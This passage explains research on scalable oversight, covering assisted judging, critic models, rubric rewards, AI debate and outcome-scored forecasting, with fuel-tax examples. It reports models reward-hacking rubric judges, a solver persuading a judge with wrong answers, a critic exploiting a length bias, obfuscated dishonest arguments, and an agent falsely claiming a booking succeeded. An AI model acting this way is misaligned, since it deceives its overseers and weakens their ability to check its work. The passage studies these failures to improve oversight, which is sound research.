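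Hardly anyone has done so with people. Evans summarised the film-review study in *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments*. A commenter, Wei Dai, called the results not very conclusive and asked whether there would be more. Ought lists no later experiment with human judges. Its two entries from 2022 are a tutorial and a software library for splitting tasks between calls to language models.

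## Judging with AI help: book summaries, code reviews and checklists

People can use AI models to help them judge other models' work on a hard question, instead of dividing the question among themselves. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) proposed building a training signal from these assisted judgments, a method they called recursive reward modelling.

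Developers begin with a task that people can judge unaided, and train a model on it with reinforcement learning from human feedback. The trained model then helps people judge attempts at a harder task, for example by summarising long documents. These judgments provide the reward for the next model. To train a model to write fantasy novels, developers might use assistant models that summarise the plot, check the grammar and describe how the characters develop. Leike and colleagues regard the method as a form of iterated amplification in which models learn from rewards instead of imitating answers.

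### A fuel tax and its assistants

Suppose a government wants a model that drafts fuel taxes. It could proceed as follows:

1. Officials train one assistant to summarise studies of fuel taxes in other countries and another to check revenue calculations. They can judge both assistants themselves, by reading a study or redoing a sum.
2. With help from these two, officials train a third assistant to review forecasts, for instance by comparing a predicted fall in traffic with what happened elsewhere.
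3. Officials compare pairs of draft taxes with the help of all three assistants, and their choices provide the reward for the drafting model.
4. The drafting model later helps officials judge a whole budget.

The officials still make the final comparison, so they decide how much a rural driver's loss counts against cleaner air. They also decide what the assistants should look at. That list has to be complete, as with the sub-questions about a transit design. Leike and colleagues suggest having one agent propose the list and another check it for omissions. If both agents miss drivers who live near a border, the model may propose a tax that leads those drivers to buy fuel abroad.

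The method also assumes that judging a result is easier than producing it. This is plausible for a novel, since many people who couldn't write a good one can recognise one, but less so for a forecast. Checking whether a tax will cut traffic by a tenth takes much the same knowledge as making the prediction. Leike and colleagues accept that the assumption can fail for yes-or-no questions, but argue that it holds again if the model has to explain its answer, since explanations are usually easier to check than to write. However, officials could find no fault with an explanation and still not know whether traffic will fall, because neither they nor the assistants can observe the future.

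It is an open question whether mistakes grow from one round to the next. An assistant that overlooks studies of failed taxes would distort the judgments that train the forecast reviewer, and the reviewer would then distort the comparison of draft taxes. People do a smaller share of the work in each round, so they have fewer chances to notice mistakes.

### Summaries of summaries

OpenAI tried a simple version of this on whole books. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) reports that a person needed over 12 hours to read a book and another hour to summarise it. Judging or writing a summary of one small piece took less than a fiftieth of that time.

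A fixed program split each book into about 200 passages of around 600 tokens. A model from the GPT-3 series summarised each passage, then summarised groups of 10 to 13 of these summaries, and repeated this until it had one summary of the whole book, usually after three rounds of combining. At each step it also received summaries of what came earlier, so it could follow the story. Labellers wrote example summaries and compared pairs of the model's attempts, and these comparisons were used to train a reward model.

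The labellers judged each summary only against the text the model had received at that step. Above the lowest level, this text consisted of other summaries, so a labeller could approve a summary that repeated an earlier mistake.

To evaluate the final summaries, Wu and colleagues chose 40 popular books published in 2020, too recent to be in the model's training data. Two people read each book, wrote their own summaries, and rated the models' summaries and each other's from 1 to 7. Just over 5 per cent of the best model's summaries got a 6 and just over 15 per cent got a 5, ratings that some human summaries also received, but on average the model's summaries were much worse than people's.

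Summaries of whole books also got lower ratings than summaries at any single step. Officials could likewise approve every part of an economic plan and be disappointed by the whole plan.

Some of the loss came from missing context. The model was given a passage of *Pride and Prejudice* in which a man asks the heroine for her hand, and it wrote that he had asked for her hand in marriage. The rest of the chapter, which the model didn't have, makes clear that he wants to dance. Labellers most often complained that the model confused characters. One summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* never mentioned that he became president. Wu and colleagues point out that a novel can build up love or resentment through details each too small for a chapter summary. A budget could similarly hurt tenants through ten small changes, none of which seems worth mentioning in its chapter's summary.

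The evidence that training on the higher levels helps is weak. Models trained only on the opening passages of books and one round of combining their summaries did about as well as models trained on every level. The last model trained on every level did worse than the one before it, and Wu and colleagues could not explain why. One possible reason is that labellers agreed less with each other when they had to work from incoherent summaries.

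Wu and colleagues think letting labellers consult the original text might have reduced the errors, but their models could take in only 2,048 tokens at once. Newer models can take in a whole novel, which removes that obstacle for books.

### Flaws a model recognises but doesn't state

An assistant can also look for faults in an answer. A person can check a criticism, which is often easier than finding the fault alone. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues tested this in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), using short summaries that each covered one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting.

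Labellers wrote as many criticisms of a summary as they could, either alone or with eight suggestions from a model. Some summaries contained a subtle flaw that another labeller had planted. Labellers found the planted flaw 27 per cent of the time without help and 45 per cent with it. The people who had planted the flaws judged 73 per cent of the unassisted criticisms valid and 71 per cent of the assisted ones, so the help did not make labellers noticeably less careful.

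More than half of the planted flaws still went unnoticed, but even this improvement could change what training rewards. Suppose a model gains 1 point for a hidden flaw that nobody notices and loses 2 points for one that somebody does. At a detection rate of 27 per cent, the model gains an average of 0.19 points per flaw. At 45 per cent, it loses an average of 0.35 points. However, these rates are for flaws that people devised, whereas training a model on assisted judgments rewards it for producing flaws that its critic misses.

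A model can sometimes detect that an answer is flawed without naming the flaw. Saunders and colleagues measured this by having a model write two answers to the same question, then choosing between them in two ways. In the first method, the model picked the answer it rated less likely to be flawed. In the second, the model criticised both answers, and the choice depended on how serious its valid criticisms were. If the first method selects better answers, the model has information about their quality that its criticisms leave out.

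Saunders and colleagues found such a gap for summaries and for a type of logic puzzle. For addition and for multiple-choice reading questions, choosing by criticism worked better. The gap for summaries stayed about the same as models became more capable, so larger models may not close it by themselves.

Not all of the unstated information would be useful to a judge. For instance, the model may recognise a careless labeller's writing style, which makes a flaw more likely but is not itself a flaw. However, the gap may be larger than it looks, because the second method had the advantage of somebody checking whether each criticism was valid. A model that reviews tax plans might give a low score to a plan that resembles past failures but list only trivial errors, so officials who read only the list would miss the warning.

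Saunders and colleagues also doubt that every question has parts that are easier to judge. For example, a question about how to deal with climate change may lead to complex economic questions, which may depend on how the climate will change.

### Planted bugs

The summaries in that study took people at most about ten minutes to judge, so help could make only a small difference. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) studied code that ChatGPT had written in response to real requests. They trained a critic, CriticGPT, from the same family of models as GPT-4.

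To create most of the training data, contractors inserted subtle bugs into code and described what was wrong. The researchers asked them to check that an existing critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. The contractors then rated several critiques of the altered code, and the researchers trained CriticGPT using a reward model based on those ratings. The inserted bug gave the contractors a partial ground truth, at least one known fault that a good critique should mention. When they rated critiques of unaltered code, they agreed less often, and the resulting critics were worse.

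CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught many more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers did. The reviewers were contractors with a median of five years' experience programming in Python, and they spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. When the code contained ChatGPT's own mistakes rather than inserted bugs, raters preferred a model's critique to a person's 63 per cent of the time.

The critics also reported bugs that didn't exist. Longer critiques caught more real bugs but contained more false alarms and trivial complaints. McAleese and colleagues controlled this balance by generating several critiques and choosing the one with the highest value of

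reward model score + c × number of passages criticised.

A higher c favours longer critiques. Someone has to choose c, which means deciding how many false alarms to accept for each additional real bug. A few missed bugs may be tolerable in a website, but they are not in a hospital's drug pump.

In another test, contractors started from CriticGPT's critique and edited it. Their reviews were more comprehensive than those of contractors working alone. Compared with CriticGPT alone, these teams caught a similar number of bugs and reported fewer that didn't exist. The contractors often kept or deleted CriticGPT's comments but less often added their own. They therefore mainly filtered its comments, which can remove false alarms but can't find bugs that CriticGPT missed.

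Both sets of test code contained only bugs that a contractor had inserted or already spotted. The catch rates are therefore weak evidence about bugs that are too hard for people to find. There is some evidence that critics can help with those too. CriticGPT found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated flawless, and most of these tasks did not involve code.

Officials could train a critic of tax plans in the same way, for instance by inserting a forecast that ignores drivers who switch to electric cars. But they can insert only the kinds of mistake they understand, which excludes mistakes about economic effects that economists have not yet discovered.

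### Grading by checklist

People still have to decide how much CriticGPT's comments matter. With a written checklist, or rubric, they can decide this in advance, so that a model can grade thousands of answers without them. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes using checklists in training to grade the reasoning behind answers that a program can check, or to provide a reward for answers that no program can check.

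A language model can write the checklist instead of a person. The method in *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) gives a model the question and a reference answer, and asks it for a list of weighted criteria. Each criterion is essential (a critical fact or safety check), important (such as a key step in the reasoning), optional (a matter of style or extra depth) or a pitfall (a common mistake or omission). The instructions describe the reference answer as ideal but not necessarily complete.

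In the version that *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes, another model, the judge, reads an answer once and gives each criterion a score of 1 if the answer satisfies it and 0 if not. The reward is the weighted average

(w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w_K s_K) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_K),

where w is a criterion's weight, s is its score and K is the number of criteria. Here is how two briefings on a fuel tax might do on an invented checklist:

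| Criterion | Weight | Briefing A | Briefing B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimates the revenue (essential) | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Says which households would pay most (important) | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Describes the results of a similar tax elsewhere (important) | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Fits on two pages (optional) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **Reward** | | **0.75** | **0.92** |

The weights contain value judgments, like the welfare formula in the simulated economy. Someone decided that knowing who pays matters less than knowing the revenue.

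Now suppose that the foreign tax in briefing B is invented, and that the briefing also wrongly claims that the tax needs no new law. The judge was wrong to accept the invented example. The false legal claim didn't affect the reward because no criterion covers it. A better judge might catch the invented tax, but even a perfect judge would ignore the legal claim if it followed the checklist.

### When models learn the checklist

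*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports both kinds of failure. In some cases, the judge used for training counted criteria as met when stronger judges did not. In others, the checklist itself was the problem. Strong language models preferred the trained model to the original when they compared the two using the checklist, but the same class of judges preferred the original when they compared answers without it. A model can learn to cover every listed point while its answers become less accurate, less relevant or more long-winded. Stronger checking of the criteria reduced the preference for the original model but did not eliminate it.

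Language models made the judgments both with and without the checklist, so the result is good evidence that the checklist left out something that affects these models' judgments, but weaker evidence about what people value.

Developers can watch for the first kind of failure during training. In *Rubric Dropout*, a stronger judge from a different model family grades the same answers as the training judge every 20 steps. If the training judge always scores 0.1 points too high, the gap between the two scores stays constant. If the gap grows, the model is probably learning the training judge's biases. This check resembles the gold-model experiments and has a similar weakness, since it can't detect mistakes that both judges make or criteria missing from a checklist they share.

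The remedy in the paper's title is named after dropout, which randomly leaves out parts of a system during training. Leaving out criteria might stop a model from relying on any one of them, but it can't add missing criteria.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, deliberately give the judge known biases. They can then identify when a model starts to exploit a bias, test whether an agent that reads the training logs can detect it, and compare how easily models discover and exploit different biases. As with the planted bugs, though, success on biases the researchers chose doesn't guarantee success on those they haven't thought of.

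### Learning the checklist from results

Judges can also mistake a confident report of success for success. In one case, an airline's AI agent told a customer that it had booked a flight, although the booking system had returned a message that the payment amount didn't add up. A judge using a general checklist passed the attempt. In *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent such mistakes by using real outcomes to improve the checklist.

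The researchers collected records of customer-service attempts and used the simulated company's database to determine which had succeeded. A 7-billion-parameter language model judged these attempts using the general checklist. When its judgment was wrong, they had a model revise the checklist using the correct result. Under the final version, the judge had to look for specific evidence, such as whether the agent's tools had returned errors.

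They then tested both checklists on 62 new attempts, 52 of which had failed. The judge passed 9 of the failures with the general checklist and 6 with the revised one. Quinn and colleagues say the revised checklist passed failures "about half as often", but 6 is only a third less than 9. The difference comes from three attempts that the judge passed only with the general checklist. If the checklists were equally good, three disagreements would still all favour the same one about a quarter of the time. On a set of online shopping tasks, the judge passed 23 of 47 failures with the general checklist and 22 with the revised one.

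With either checklist, the judge also passed only 2 of the 10 customer-service attempts that had succeeded. Rejecting every attempt would have been right 84 per cent of the time, whereas the judge using the revised checklist was right 77 per cent of the time. Quinn and colleagues argue that passing a failure is worse than rejecting a success, because a company might then release a broken agent. That is reasonable for a final check before release, but in training, a judge that rejects most successful attempts would rarely reward the agent for succeeding.

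Quinn and colleagues did not train an agent against the revised checklist, so nobody knows whether its small advantage would remain after optimisation. The method also needs a reliable record of which attempts succeeded, which a company can get for a booking task by checking whether the booking exists. A government has no such record of whether a fuel tax was a good idea. Even ten years later, it would have to separate the tax's effects from those of oil prices and new cars.

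## Debate between AI systems before a human judge

An official who receives a model's criticism of a tax plan still has to decide whether the criticism is right. Letting the model that wrote the plan respond could help. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) turned this kind of exchange into a training method.

Two AI systems, usually copies of the same model, each answer the same question. They then take turns making short statements, and a person decides which system gave the most true, useful information. Only one can win, so they have no reason to cooperate. The person's decision is the training signal, and developers can train a reward model to imitate it so that people don't have to judge every debate. After training, a user needs only the answer.

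The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, a system wins most reliably by giving an answer its opponent can't refute. Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show whether the claim is true for a given kind of question.

"AI Safety via Debate" gives an example in which someone asks two systems where to go on holiday. One suggests Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The debate follows this single line of argument and leaves out others, such as those about beaches or the weather. If both systems always choose their strongest reply, the judge can infer from how the debate ends how the omitted arguments would have gone.

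### Why a short debate could settle a hard question

Irving and colleagues support this idea with complexity theory, which classifies problems by the computing resources they need. Suppose the judge is a program that can do only quick checks. On its own, it can settle questions that are quick to answer. If a system proposes solutions, the judge can also settle questions whose answers are hard to find but quick to check, such as how to complete a sudoku. If two systems argue against each other for enough turns, the judge can settle any question that a computer could answer with a moderate amount of memory, even if the computation would take longer than the age of the universe.

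The board game Go illustrates why debate might help a human judge. Whether a position is winning depends on more continuations than anyone could list. But if two perfect players play on from that position, a novice can count the final score and learn who was winning in the original position.

The players have to be perfect, or at least very good and evenly matched. Otherwise a strong system could win with a false answer that a weaker one fails to refute. The honest system may also need an impossible amount of computation. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) addresses this problem with new rules. The judge also has to get the last, simplest question right. But people tend to accept arguments for what they already believe, and Irving and colleagues don't know whether human judges are good enough.

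### A dispute over 1,024 log lines

Suppose two systems have read 1,024 lines of a network log. System A reports 37 suspicious lines and system B reports 45. The judge has time to read one line.

Each system states how many suspicious lines are in each half of the log. The judge checks that each system's two numbers add up to its total, and the debate moves to a half on which the systems disagree. They split that half again, and so on:

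| Halvings | Lines in dispute | A's count | B's count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1–1,024 | 37 | 45 |
| 1 | 513–1,024 | 17 | 25 |
| 2 | 513–768 | 9 | 14 |
| 5 | 673–704 | 1 | 3 |
| 10 | 690 | 0 | 1 |

After ten halvings, the systems disagree about line 690, which the judge reads. If the line is harmless, A wins. A log of a million lines would take only twenty halvings.

If all of A's counts are true and B's total is wrong, B will lose, because at least one of B's halves must also be wrong, and so on down to a single line. But checking that line only settles who was right about it, not whose total was closer. If A misread one line and B made up most of its numbers, B could win by steering the debate to A's mistake. The method also misses any attack that can't be seen in a single line.

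A dispute over a tax reform is harder to split cleanly. Suppose the systems disagree about whether a higher fuel tax will leave a country's households better off in ten years. They could consider rural and urban households separately, but the effects on the two groups depend on each other. If city drivers switch to buses, fuel gets cheaper for everyone else, and the bus company may cut rural routes to handle the extra city passengers.

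They could split the ten years instead. Irving and colleagues warn that this fails when chance is involved, because a system can choose a series of events in which each step is plausible but the whole is not. If a forecast assumes a lucky event every year, and each has a one-in-five chance, no single year looks absurd, but the chance of all ten happening is about one in 10 million.

The systems could also argue about the evidence study by study. But if the case for a tax rests on thirty weak studies that mostly agree, showing that one is flawed hardly affects it. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if it was overstated, but they add that people often find such arguments hard to judge. However the systems split the question, the debate ends with a guess about how much somebody will drive in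 2036, or a disagreement about how much a rural driver's loss matters, rather than with a line that the judge can read.

### Judges who had not read the story

Most of the early evidence comes from experiments in which the judge lacked information. In Irving and colleagues' experiment, the judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. It recognised 59.4 per cent of digits when the pixels were chosen at random. When two programs argued for different digits by choosing which pixels to reveal, the one arguing for the correct digit won 88.9 per cent of the time. The programs could choose misleading pixels but could not lie about what a pixel showed.

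Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) tested debate between people in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. The debaters, many of them from New York University's debate team, read a science-fiction story and argued for two answers to a question about it, one right and one wrong. The judges had not read the story, but the debaters could show them short quotations that software confirmed as genuine. For comparison, other judges questioned a single consultant, whom the researchers had told to defend the wrong answer half of the time.

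*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) ran a similar test with language models as the debaters. The table gives the percentage of questions the judges got right.

| Judges and debaters | No help | One consultant | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People judging people (Michael and colleagues) | – | 74 | 84 |
| People judging GPT-4 (Michael and colleagues) | – | 80 | 78 |
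| People judging GPT-4 Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | 60 | 78 | 88 |
| Language models judging GPT-4 Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | 48 | 54 | 76 |

Debate made no difference with GPT-4, probably because the model was a poor debater. It repeated quotations and often failed to respond to its opponent. Khan and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write 16 versions of each argument and used the one that another model rated most persuasive.

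They also varied how persuasive the models were. More persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate, but more persuasive consultants made them less accurate. This is the best evidence so far that persuasive skill can help a judge when the persuader faces an opponent. Michael and colleagues saw the same pattern when they replaced GPT-4 with skilled people. When their human consultants defended the wrong answer, they fooled the judge 40 per cent of the time.

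The comparison with a consultant makes debate look better than it would against most real advisers, because the consultant has to defend the wrong answer half of the time. A more serious limitation is that the judges could have answered the questions themselves if they had read the story. The debaters had to find the right passage and show it to them. Officials judging a tax plan can usually get the documents, but they may not know what to conclude from them.

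### Judges who saw everything but lacked the skill

Debate has shown weaker results when the judge has all the information but is less capable than the debaters. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) tests weak language models as judges on a range of tasks, including some where the judge sees everything the debaters see. On these tasks, debate beat consultancy but had no clear advantage over letting the judge answer alone.

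*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examines when debate helps. A strong model solved programming problems or visual puzzles, and a copy of it assessed whether each solution was right and argued for that assessment. A weaker model, which saw both the problem and the solution, then judged the solution. No model had to defend an answer it had assessed as wrong.

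Debate helped in three of the five pairs of models. It raised the judge's score, which gave equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions, by 7 to 16 points over a version with no critic, mainly by making the judge less likely to accept wrong solutions. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising a wrong solution, and the judge often summarised the critic's opinion instead of checking it. Elasky and colleagues warn that five pairs are too few to establish a rule. They also found that leaving out the rebuttals made no measurable difference, so most of the benefit came from a single critique, as with CriticGPT.

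People may gain more from debate than models do. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated claims about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as whether there are safety concerns about mirror life. About half of the human judges started with a false belief about the general topic. Reading a debate raised their accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, but talking to a consultant did not help. Among the model judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, though that drop could be due to chance.

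The human result is less impressive than the 16-point gain suggests, because judges chose between only two answers. The percentages are consistent with a group of 92 judges, which is too small for 57.6 per cent to be clearly better than chance. When several people judged each debate and more confident judges' votes counted for more, accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent. A system trained on those verdicts would still be rewarded on the basis of a wrong one about a third of the time.

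### Training models by debate

None of these experiments trained a model on the verdicts. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind did so on competition-style maths problems in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained one model both to write solutions, as the solver, and to attack them, as the critic. A weaker model, which did not change during training, voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic got the rest. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

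Without a critic, the solver learned to persuade the judge with wrong answers. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell, as in the gold-model experiments. With a critic, the judge's verdicts kept matching the correct answers for much longer, and the solver's accuracy stayed close to its peak. Accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent with the critic and 72.6 per cent without it. A model trained on the correct answers reached 77.3 per cent, so the critic closed about 45 per cent of the gap.

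Two percentage points is a small difference, and the stability may matter more. A developer without correct answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so it helps if training for too long does little harm. Some of the stability may come from slower learning, though, because Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter for debate and used only half of each batch to train the solver.

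The critic also learned to cheat. In early runs its critiques grew longer, and it won on almost every problem because the judge was biased towards long critiques. Limiting critiques to 150 words solved this but stopped the critic from explaining complicated errors. Kenton and colleagues think a debater will probably exploit the judge unless developers prevent it. They describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, also from 2026, in which the solver became more accurate but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

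A critic that wins every time is easy to notice, but if the solver and the critic each exploited a different weakness in the judge, the win rate could stay near 50% while the verdicts became meaningless. On maths problems, the researchers would discover this by checking the answers, but a government that trained tax advisers this way could not.

### A flaw that nobody can find

A judge who makes no mistakes can still reward the wrong system. Beth Barnes described this problem, known as obfuscated arguments, in 2020. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) explains it with an example about prime numbers.

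A dishonest system could claim that a number is prime when it is the product of two secret primes, each hundreds of digits long. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime, but no known method can find its factors in a reasonable time. The dishonest system divides the possible factors up to the number's square root into ten ranges and claims that each range contains no factor. Its opponent knows that one of these ten claims is false but not which. If the opponent has to pick one to challenge, it will probably pick a true one and lose.

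In the log example, the honest system could count the suspicious lines in each half, but here it can detect that the whole argument is wrong without being able to find the faulty part. Brown-Cohen and colleagues report that such arguments arose without prompting in earlier experiments. For example, a revenue forecast for a fuel tax might rest on 200 assumptions that each look reasonable, although forecasts built this way have nearly always been too high. An honest critic could be confident that the total is wrong but unable to name a bad assumption.

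Shifting the burden of proof doesn't help, because a critic who could win by saying that there must be a mistake somewhere could defeat every long argument, including the correct ones. The rules that Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed in 2023 avoid this problem by requiring a system to write out its whole argument in a form people can check. This gives up the main attraction of debate, that the judge has to look at only a small part of the argument.

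Prover-estimator debate gives the two systems different jobs:

1. The prover breaks its claim into subclaims.
2. The estimator gives the probability that each subclaim is true.
3. The prover picks one subclaim and says whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low.
4. The systems repeat this with the chosen subclaim until it is simple enough for a person to judge.

The prover earns a reward for finding errors in the estimator's probabilities. In a simplified version with one round, it gains or loses

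direction × (truth − probability),

where truth is 1 for a true subclaim and 0 for a false one, and direction is +1 if the prover said "too low" and −1 if it said "too high".

Suppose neither system knows which of the ten ranges contains the factor. The estimator gives each subclaim ("no factor in this range") a 90 per cent chance of being true. If the prover picks one and says "too low", it gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, so its average gain is zero. Its average gain from saying "too high" is also zero. The estimator can therefore rate the overall claim as false without locating the flaw.

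Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can avoid losing to any dishonest prover with only moderately more computation, if each step has few subclaims. In their bound, each extra subclaim multiplies the estimator's work by about eight. An honest prover can also win, but only if it knows the answers to its subclaims and its argument is stable.

An argument is stable if small doubts about its subclaims create only a small doubt about its conclusion. More exactly, if each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a ρε chance of being wrong, for some modest number ρ. Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the conclusion is that most studies do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn it, so ρ is 4. If a conclusion needs all of twenty subclaims to be true, ρ is 20, because a 5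 per cent chance of error in each could add up to a 100 per cent chance that the conclusion is wrong.

If the prover can't find a stable argument, it loses even when its claim is true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this the right way to fail, since the judge can't tell a true unstable argument from a false one. An argument for a fuel tax might succeed if it rested on many independent studies, but probably not if it rested on a long chain of cause and effect, from fuel prices to where people live to rents.

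The average reward guaranteed to an honest prover can also be very small. The minimum is 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of times the systems split a claim. For d = 5, that is 1/4,096 when ρ is 4 and 1/64,000,000 when ρ is 20. The actual reward could be higher, but one that small would be hard to learn from. An earlier version of the paper had an error in its main theorem, which three researchers who joined later found and corrected by changing the definition of stability.

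### When the more persuasive side wins

A debate's verdict is a proxy for truth, and training makes AI systems better at winning it. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues measured how strongly current models can influence people in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026). Participants rated their agreement with a statement about British policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a persuader, and rated it again. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved people 8.3 points further than a chat about a different topic did. AI systems moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did, even though the debaters had prepared for hours and could win £1,000.

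In another experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with a chat about something else, talking to an AI system raised the average donation by about 21 pence, and talking to a professional fundraiser raised it by about 7 pence. When Hackenburg and colleagues asked people about the policies again five to ten months later, the effect of talking to an AI system had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Such fading would not help much in training by debate, because a judge gives a verdict straight away.

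The AI systems' advantage seems to come from how much they write. They wrote 294 words per message, while the debaters wrote 54. When limited to human length and speed, the AI systems did no better than debaters who had practised against them. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of factual claims per conversation predicted persuasion well, and better than the number of accurate claims. Participants could hardly tell when a persuader was making things up.

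None of these persuaders had an opponent, so the study is closer to consultancy than to debate. In a debate, an opponent can point out an invented statistic. But an unrestricted AI system made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and an opponent that answers them all doubles what the judge has to read. Irving and colleagues want judges to decide against a system if its opponent refutes even one of its claims, though they expect people to find this unnatural. Word limits also help, and most of the successful experiments had them.

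The debater defending the true answer seems most likely to win when the judge can easily check the decisive point. Khan and colleagues' judges could trust the quotations, and the judge of a maths debate can redo a step. There are signs that debate works less well when judges have no such check. When Carro and colleagues had groups of similar judges discuss their verdicts, a judge who alone had the right answer gave it up more often than a judge who alone had the wrong answer. The opposite happened in groups of dissimilar judges.

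In a debate about a fuel tax, an opponent could expose a misquoted study or a mistake in the revenue calculation. If the dispute comes down to whether traffic will fall by 5 or 10 per cent, and neither system has better evidence, the judge will probably choose the more persuasive one, and training will reinforce whatever made it persuasive. Irving and colleagues want judges to reward a system that admits it doesn't know, as long as it can show that nobody could know. The best answer might be "somewhere between 2 and 15 per cent". A judge would have to prefer that to a confident answer of 10 per cent, and would also have to notice when a system claims not to know something it could have worked out.

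## Forecasts scored by what later happens

When two AI systems disagree about whether a fuel tax will cut traffic by 5 or 10 per cent, a judge can only guess who is right, but in a few years anyone can look up the traffic figures. A developer could wait for those figures and use them as the training signal. A forecaster trained this way gains nothing from sounding persuasive, because its reward depends only on what happened.

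### Why honesty gives the best score

The usual way to score a probability forecast is the Brier score, (p − y)², where p is the forecast and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the event happens, a forecast of 0.8 scores 0.04 and a forecast of 0.5 scores 0.25. If it doesn't happen, the forecast of 0.8 scores 0.64.

Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability q but reports p. Its expected cost is

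q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The last term doesn't depend on the report, and the term before it is zero only if p = q, so the honest report has the lowest expected loss. Scoring rules with this property are called strictly proper. A forecaster that believes the probability is 0.7 expects to lose 0.21 by reporting 0.7, 0.25 by reporting 0.9, and 0.30 by reporting 1. Officials who like confident briefings would reward an adviser for exaggerating to 0.9, but under the Brier score the exaggeration increases the adviser's expected loss.

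The log score, another strictly proper rule, is the natural logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened. It penalises confident mistakes much more heavily than the Brier score does. A forecast of 0.999 for an event that doesn't happen receives a penalty of about 1 under the Brier score but 6.9 under the log score. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) compares models trained with five proper rules. The model trained on the Brier score was best at telling events that happened from events that didn't, while the one trained on the log score had the best calibration, meaning its probabilities most closely matched how often events happened. All five rules reward honesty, but they differ in how they penalise the errors of a model that has not fully learned the task.

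### Ten thousand questions from a betting site

On Polymarket, a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 60 cents suggests a probability of about 60 per cent. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a 14-billion-parameter language model on 10,000 Polymarket questions whose answers were known, and later added 100,000 questions that a program had generated. For each question they picked a random date before it closed, gave the model news headlines from before that date, and rewarded it with the negative Brier score. They then tested it on 1,265 later questions:

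| Forecaster | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Always saying 50 per cent | 0.250 |
| The model before training | 0.215 |
| OpenAI's o1, a much larger model | 0.202 |
| The trained model, combining seven forecasts | 0.190 |
| Polymarket prices at the same moment | 0.151 |

Training closed about two-fifths of the gap between the original model and the market. The trained model also made a profit on simulated bets against market prices. A forecaster that is less accurate than the market can still do this if it is sometimes right where the market is wrong. However, several of the researchers work for Lightning Rod Labs, the company whose system generated the extra questions.

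A training algorithm can undo the effect of a proper scoring rule. One common algorithm samples several forecasts for the same question and divides their rewards by how much those rewards vary. Suppose an event happens nine times out of ten, and the algorithm samples forecasts of 0.9 and 1. When the event happens, the forecast of 1 scores better by 0.01, and when it doesn't, the forecast of 1 scores worse by 0.19, so 0.9 is better on average. The division makes both differences the same size. Because the forecast of 1 scores better nine times out of ten, training then pushes the model towards certainty. When Turtel and colleagues used this algorithm, 39.3 per cent of the model's forecasts were in the lowest or highest tenth of the scale, many of them exactly 0 or 1. When they left out the division, the share fell to 7.9 per cent.

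### Keeping the answers out

Training on past events is fast because nobody has to wait for the outcome, but the outcome may leak to the model. Its original training text may describe the event, or a news search may return a misdated article that reports it. Choosing only questions that already have answers can also reveal the outcome. If somebody asks in January whether a minister will resign by December, and the question has an answer by March, the answer is almost certainly yes, because a no could not be confirmed until December.

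Turtel and colleagues therefore tested the model only on questions whose scheduled closing date had passed, and began the test period after the last training question had resolved. They had another model flag headlines that revealed later events. They also showed the model each training question only once, because it would have started to memorise the answers on a second pass.

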